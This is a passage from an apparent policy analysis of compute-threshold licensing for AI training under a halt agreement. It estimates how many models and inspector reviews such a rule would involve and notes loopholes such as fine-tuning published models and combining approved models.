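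Developers could train the small general model without review. This is probably harmless now. But if training became ten times as efficient each year, then in two years the same 9 × 10^21 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP today, and the lower limit would have to fall.

The rule would allow the honest version of the medical assistant. It would also license the weather model, and Evo 2 and the driving model if their developers could justify the size of the runs. The decision on Evo 2 would cover only its general ability, so a government worried about biological weapons would need a separate check. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without data from viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and found that it did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. But they also published the model, and Epoch AI points out that other people can fine-tune a published model on the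 missing data and recover the ability.

Developers can also combine approved models without training anything. Epoch AI's database of biology models includes research agents that use other models as tools. An old language model that operates a new protein model may do things that neither can do alone, and a rule about training wouldn't apply to the combination.

### How many projects would need review?

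Nobody has published a current count of the training runs that such a rule would cover, but older counts allow a rough estimate. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number likely to be above that threshold at 324 or more in May 2025.

The list grew by 157 models, or about 135 a year, if all 86 uncertain models were above 10^23, and by 243, or about 210 a year, if none were. Some of the additions may be older models that the researchers missed the first time, which would make both rates too high.

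Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the total above 10^23 was three to six times as large. If the same ratio holds for yearly numbers, 20 to 65 new models pass 10^24 each year. No comparable count exists for 10^22, although Rahman and colleagues found hundreds of models above it by 2024. Applying the ratio again gives an estimate of 440 to 1,400 new models a year above 10^22.

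The table's last column assumes that two inspectors, the minimum under the draft by Scher and colleagues, spend four weeks on each project and work 46 weeks a year. Both week figures are invented, since nobody has published how much of inspectors' time such a review takes.

| Review everything above | Known models in mid-2025 | New models a year (estimate) | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
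| 10^22 FLOP | No count | 440 to 1,400 | 75 to 240 |
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | 135 to 210 | 23 to 37 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | 20 to 65 | 4 to 11 |

Even the highest figure would be a modest workload for an international agency, but the actual number of runs to review could be several times larger. The counts leave out unpublished models, and a developer may do several large runs for each model it releases. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, but the agency would have to review both runs under a halt agreement.

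Reviewing post-training could add a lot of work. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, an ordinary adaptation needs a review only when the original model is above 10^24 FLOP. There were 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025. If each were adapted ten times a year (another invented figure), that would add 500 to 1,000 reviews, which could double the total at the lowest threshold.

A halt would reduce the number of licence applications for the largest models. Most models above 10^24 FLOP are general-purpose, so their developers would have no listed aim under which to apply. In the 2024 list by Rahman and colleagues, only 7 of the 81 large models had no training on language or text. If the same share applied to the 20 to 65 models a year above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would receive two to six applications a year for such models, plus some for biology models, because the list counts protein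 models as language models.

For the same reason, the 14-day procedure would save scientists a lot of time but inspectors only a little. Most applications between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would probably involve text or code and need the full set of tests. An agency short of staff could raise the lower limit to 10^23 FLOP and do about a fifth of the work, but it would know nothing about new general-purpose models trained with as much as 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

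The estimates are also out of date, and the numbers have been rising quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's compute threshold within months. A halt would stop most growth at that scale, but not growth in domain models or adaptations of old models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that regulators who underestimate the number of models may not build enough capacity to enforce their rules. If a halt required written approval, a shortage of inspectors would delay every applicant, including the weather service.
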